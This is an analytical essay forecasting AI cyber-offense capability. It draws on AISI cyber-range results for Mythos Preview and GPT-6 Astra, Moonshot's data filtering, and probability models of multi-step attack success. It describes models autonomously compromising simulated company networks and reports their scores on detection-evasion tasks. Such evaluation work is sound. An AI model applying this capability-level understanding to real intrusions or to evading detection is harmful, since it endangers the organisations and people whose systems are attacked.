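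The Chinese company Moonshot has since provided something closer to an experiment. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The predecessor and the unfiltered result are 57.5 points apart, and 48 of those points (83%) remained after the removal. That percentage slightly overstates general ability's contribution, because points are harder to gain near the top of a test. The S-curves in this field correct for this by using the log-odds of a score, ln(s/(1 − s)).

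| Version | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% | −0.71 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% | 1.45 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% | 2.25 |

On that scale, about 73% of the gain remained, so most of the improvement seems not to have depended on the material Moonshot removed. A forecaster who assumed that a model without that material would stay at its predecessor's level would have predicted a score 48 points too low.

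The filter may have missed some attack material, and the remaining gain could reflect better post-training as well as a better base model. One hacking test also can't show how the model would perform on longer attacks, where a small gap in specialist knowledge might stop it completely. Moonshot has published the weights, so other people can fine-tune the model on what the company left out, which makes the filtered score a poor guide to what the model will eventually be able to do.

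### Why success on a long attack jumps

AISI's first large cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. If a model must pass every step, has the same chance p of passing each one, and cannot retry, it completes the attack with probability p³².

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
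|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 72% |

Retries make the rise steeper. If a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time can retry each failed step once with the same chance, its success rate per step rises to 99%. Its chance of finishing then rises from 3% to 72%, although its basic skill hasn't changed. This may partly explain why larger token budgets help so much. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on two ranges, found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau.

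AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results that allow a test of this arithmetic. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. If a run ends at the first failed step, the average number of steps completed should be

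p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

Solving this for p gives the completion rate that each average implies.

| Model | Average steps | Implied p | Implied completions in 10 attempts | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0.953 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 0.976 | 4.6 | 3 |

The formula's predictions are about the right size but too high both times. Chance could account for either result, since a model with Opus 4.6's implied success rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. But both errors are in the same direction, as one would expect if some steps are much harder than others. If a model has a 99% chance of completing each of 31 steps and a 41% chance of completing one harder step, it finishes 30% of the time, just as Mythos Preview did. If its chance on the harder step rises to 99%, it finishes 72% of the time.

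Mythos Preview's results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, also fit this account. The first version got stuck in one part of the range and never completed it. A later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. Under the equal-steps formula, a rise in p from 0.963 to 0.984 is enough to explain the change on The Last Ones, and with so few attempts, some of the change could be chance. AISI concluded that its estimates of what frontier AI can do can change noticeably with a later version of a model, so a forecast has to specify which version it is about.

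Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, but a developer that had seen this average had good reason to expect a somewhat better model to finish sometimes. The developer would also need to know which steps stopped Opus 4.6, because a general improvement might not help with those.

### What OpenAI knew about Astra, and when

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. The dates OpenAI has published show roughly how early it knew this.

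At the beginning of August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and related fields, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of evaluations and expert judgment, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Experts then watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working exploits. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

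OpenAI did not say what stage of training Astra had reached on August 7, but pre-training of the version it tested was almost certainly over, and at least some post-training had taken place. The model could carry out long tasks as an agent and had written a series of mathematical proofs, which a raw base model can't do reliably. OpenAI was also monitoring its chain of thought during training and evaluation. OpenAI says it held back some of the larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra and restarted the main one on August 28.

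The public warning came from testing a trained model, too late to affect the decision to pre-train it. Neither of OpenAI's announcements mentions an earlier forecast that Astra would reach the Critical level. The closest thing on record is OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to plan as though every new model could reach the lower level, High. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so it had about six months between the two levels. Pachocki's remark that cyber abilities emerged below a loss of 0.8 came in November, after the results were known. OpenAI may have made private forecasts, but even if it did, it still hadn't finished its precautions by August.

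Even with the finished model, testers reached somewhat different conclusions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that success rose from 94% to 100% on short network-attack tasks and from 85% to 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation. Skill at avoiding detection hardly changed, at 52% against 51%. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts did see Astra break hardened software, though the targets and tools probably differed. A forecaster predicting whether a model will be classed as "Critical" therefore has to predict which of these tests the company will rely on.

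### The range that AISI expected to last

AISI began building harder ranges after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. It spent five months on Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route to the target. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

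AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the UK's hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI announced that two had, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mathur gives the counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
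|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

The forecast was wrong by at least months, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. Other forecasts have missed too. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept revising them upwards. When forecasts repeatedly err in the same direction, forecasters need to move the central estimate as well as widen the range.

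A mistake in the range may explain part of the miss. AISI had assumed in its prediction that models would first have to get in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. This made the test easier than the one AISI had intended. AISI plans to fix the mistake and test both starting positions separately.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test differed from a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching or responding, although the network did have automated protection. One standard Windows defense was also off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could defeat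 an alert security team, and Irregular's figures on avoiding detection give some reason to doubt that they could.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

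The change from no successes to all successes is hard to explain if every step is equally likely to succeed. Zero Energy has no fixed list of steps, but if an attack on it took 32 and each model had 12 attempts, the chance of success at each step, p, would have to be below about 0.914 for 12 straight failures to be more likely than not. It would have to be above about 0.998 for 12 straight successes to be more likely than not. The failure rate per step would therefore have to fall from 8.6% to 0.2%, a factor of almost fifty, between one generation and the next. Irregular's short tasks showed no improvement close to that size in the skills it measured.

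A better ability to recover from mistakes could produce such a change. If a model fails at a step 8.6% of the time but can retry twice with the same chance of success, it fails all three times only 0.06% of the time. AISI's observations support this kind of explanation. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools when something didn't work. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. A forecaster who tracked success on short tasks would have missed it, because models have little need to recover from failures on such tasks.

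AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster AI progress than has happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) reported that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75%. These measures cover AI in general, so they don't change the finding that forecasts of hacking were too low. They do suggest that a developer should correct its cyber forecasts using the errors in its past cyber forecasts, because a correction based on general AI forecasts could be in the wrong direction.

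Predicting when others will match an existing model is easier than predicting a new frontier, because forecasters don't have to guess whether the capability is possible or what a model that has it would score. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to have cyber capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, because AISI's reporting suggests that open models trail the frontier by four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would put comparable open models in the first quarter of 2027. The forecast depends on the lag staying about the same, and the lag could lengthen somewhat if more developers filter their training data as Moonshot did.
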